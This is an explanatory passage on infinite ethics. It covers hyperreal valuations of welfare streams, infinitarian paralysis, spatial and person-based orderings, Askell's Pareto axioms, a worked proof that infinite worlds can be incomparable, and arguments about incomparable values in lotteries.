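Ord proposes measuring the value of streams with hyperreal numbers, which include ordinary numbers as well as infinite and infinitely small ones. Each hyperreal can be represented by an endless sequence of ordinary numbers, and for a stream's value Ord uses the sequence of its running totals. For (1, 1, 1, …) this is 1, 2, 3, …, which he calls ω. The stream (2, 2, 2, …) is then worth 2ω and (0, 1, 1, …) is worth ω − 1, so the values of two streams can differ by an infinite or a finite amount. The method can also value gambles. A 60% chance of (2, 2, 2, …), with nothing otherwise, is worth 1.2ω, which is more than (1, 1, 1, …) for certain.

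Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree at a "large" set of positions. An ultrafilter determines which sets are large, and for every set, exactly one of that set and everything outside it is large. The running totals of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) differ at odd positions and agree at even ones. If the set of odd positions is large, the first stream is better by 1, and if the set of even positions is large, the streams are equal. Carlsmith points out that (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, …) can be better than, worse than or equal to an empty world, depending on the ultrafilter.

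Nobody can fully specify an ultrafilter, so Ord accepts only the comparisons that hold for all of them. This ranks streams exactly as the overtaking criterion does, but the hyperreals also provide a way to measure differences and evaluate gambles.

### Agents who value the whole world

These problems also affect an agent that cares about everyone in the universe. Some leading theories in cosmology imply that the universe contains infinitely many people, whose happiness and suffering may both add up to infinity. Bostrom argues in *Infinite ethics* that someone who values the total then cannot change it, because she can affect only a finite amount. He calls this infinitarian paralysis. Proposed solutions have side effects, including fanaticism.

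Carlsmith thinks the agent can escape paralysis by valuing the difference she makes instead of the world's total value. In a universe where everyone has a welfare of 1, raising ten people to 2 adds 10. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue similarly in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that, under many ways of extending total value to infinite worlds, an agent who can predictably affect only a finite part of the world can ignore the rest. This is a good answer to paralysis, but it doesn't explain how to compare worlds that differ for infinitely many people.

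Unlike moments, people don't come in an order, so their average welfare can depend on how we list them. If infinitely many people have a welfare of 2 and infinitely many have −1, listing them alternately gives an average of ½, while listing three at −1 for every one at 2 gives −¼. A commenter on *On infinite ethics* cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes's view that such paradoxes disappear once we state which finite process approaches the infinite case. Stating a process produces an answer, but an impartial agent still has no reason to prefer one list of people to another.

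Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan suggested in 1997 that the order could be based on position in space, so that we compare the value inside a region as it expands evenly in all directions. Carlsmith objects that this method makes it good to pull an infinite line of happy planets closer together, even if nobody notices, and good enough to justify creating any finite number of miserable worlds.

Comparing worlds person by person can also give a different answer from comparing them day by day. In an example Carlsmith adapts from James Cain, infinitely many immortal people start out happy, and on day *n* person *n* becomes miserable forever. On any day, infinitely many people are happy and only finitely many are miserable, but each person is happy for a finite time and then miserable forever. Carlsmith thinks what happens to people matters more, so he counts this as a bad world.

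He also considers giving each person a weight that depends on how easily a computer program can pick them out. In one version, people live in numbered rooms, the first four people have a combined weight of ¾, and everyone else together has ¼. If those four have a welfare of 1 and everyone else has −1, the world scores ½, even though infinitely many people in it are miserable. The weights work like discounting and have the same drawback.

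### Worlds that can't be compared

Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, argues that any ranking of worlds should respect sensitivity for people. If two worlds contain the same people, and one is better for some of them and worse for nobody, it is better. She adds three more axioms:

- The ranking is transitive.
- We can rearrange which people have which lives.
- If one world is at least as good as another, the same is true of any pair of worlds with the same qualities.

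Askell derives from these axioms that infinite worlds are very often incomparable, even if they have no people in common. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) gives a short proof that similar axioms rule out a complete ranking. We can follow the proof using three worlds whose people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

- *W*: (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)
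- *V*: (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- *W*⁻: (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

Swapping person 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on turns *W* into *V* and *V* into *W*. If *W* were better than *V*, then *V* would also be better than *W*, so they must be equally good or incomparable. Swapping 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on turns *V* and *W*⁻ into each other, so they are also equally good or incomparable. If both pairs were equally good, *W* and *W*⁻ would be too, by transitivity. But *W* is better than *W*⁻ for person 1 and worse for nobody, so at least one pair is incomparable.

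A stronger form of impartiality counts two worlds as equally good whenever we can match up their people so that each pair has the same welfare. This contradicts sensitivity. *W* and *W*⁻ both contain infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at 0, so we can match up their people this way and the two worlds would count as equally good, although *W* is better.

Incomparability causes problems too, since it leaves gaps like the graduate's between law and the clarinet. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, argue against incomparable values of any kind. Suppose law and the clarinet are incomparable for each of two graduates, even if law comes with a raise. In one lottery, a coin toss gives both of them law or both the clarinet. In another, the toss decides which of them gets law with a raise, and the other gets the clarinet. Each graduate has a better prospect in the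 second lottery, so it seems better overall, yet none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first. Whichever two outcomes we compare, one graduate has law in one and the clarinet in the other. Someone who accepts incomparability must therefore deny that the second lottery is better, or accept that a lottery can be better even when none of its outcomes is.

The argument gives us a reason to reject at least one of Askell's axioms, but each is hard to give up. If we reject sensitivity, helping someone without making anyone else worse off may not improve the world. *W* could be better than *V* just because of who the happy people are if we instead reject the axiom about qualities. Carlsmith finds serious drawbacks in every reply he surveys, and thinks the problem undermines hopes for a simple utilitarian theory.

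An agent can't ignore the problem just because it expects to affect only finitely many people. Tarsney and Wilkinson acknowledge that in some improbable but possible physical scenarios, actions have predictable effects on infinitely many people. If the agent gives these scenarios any positive probability and can't compare their outcomes, its ordinary options may become incomparable too.
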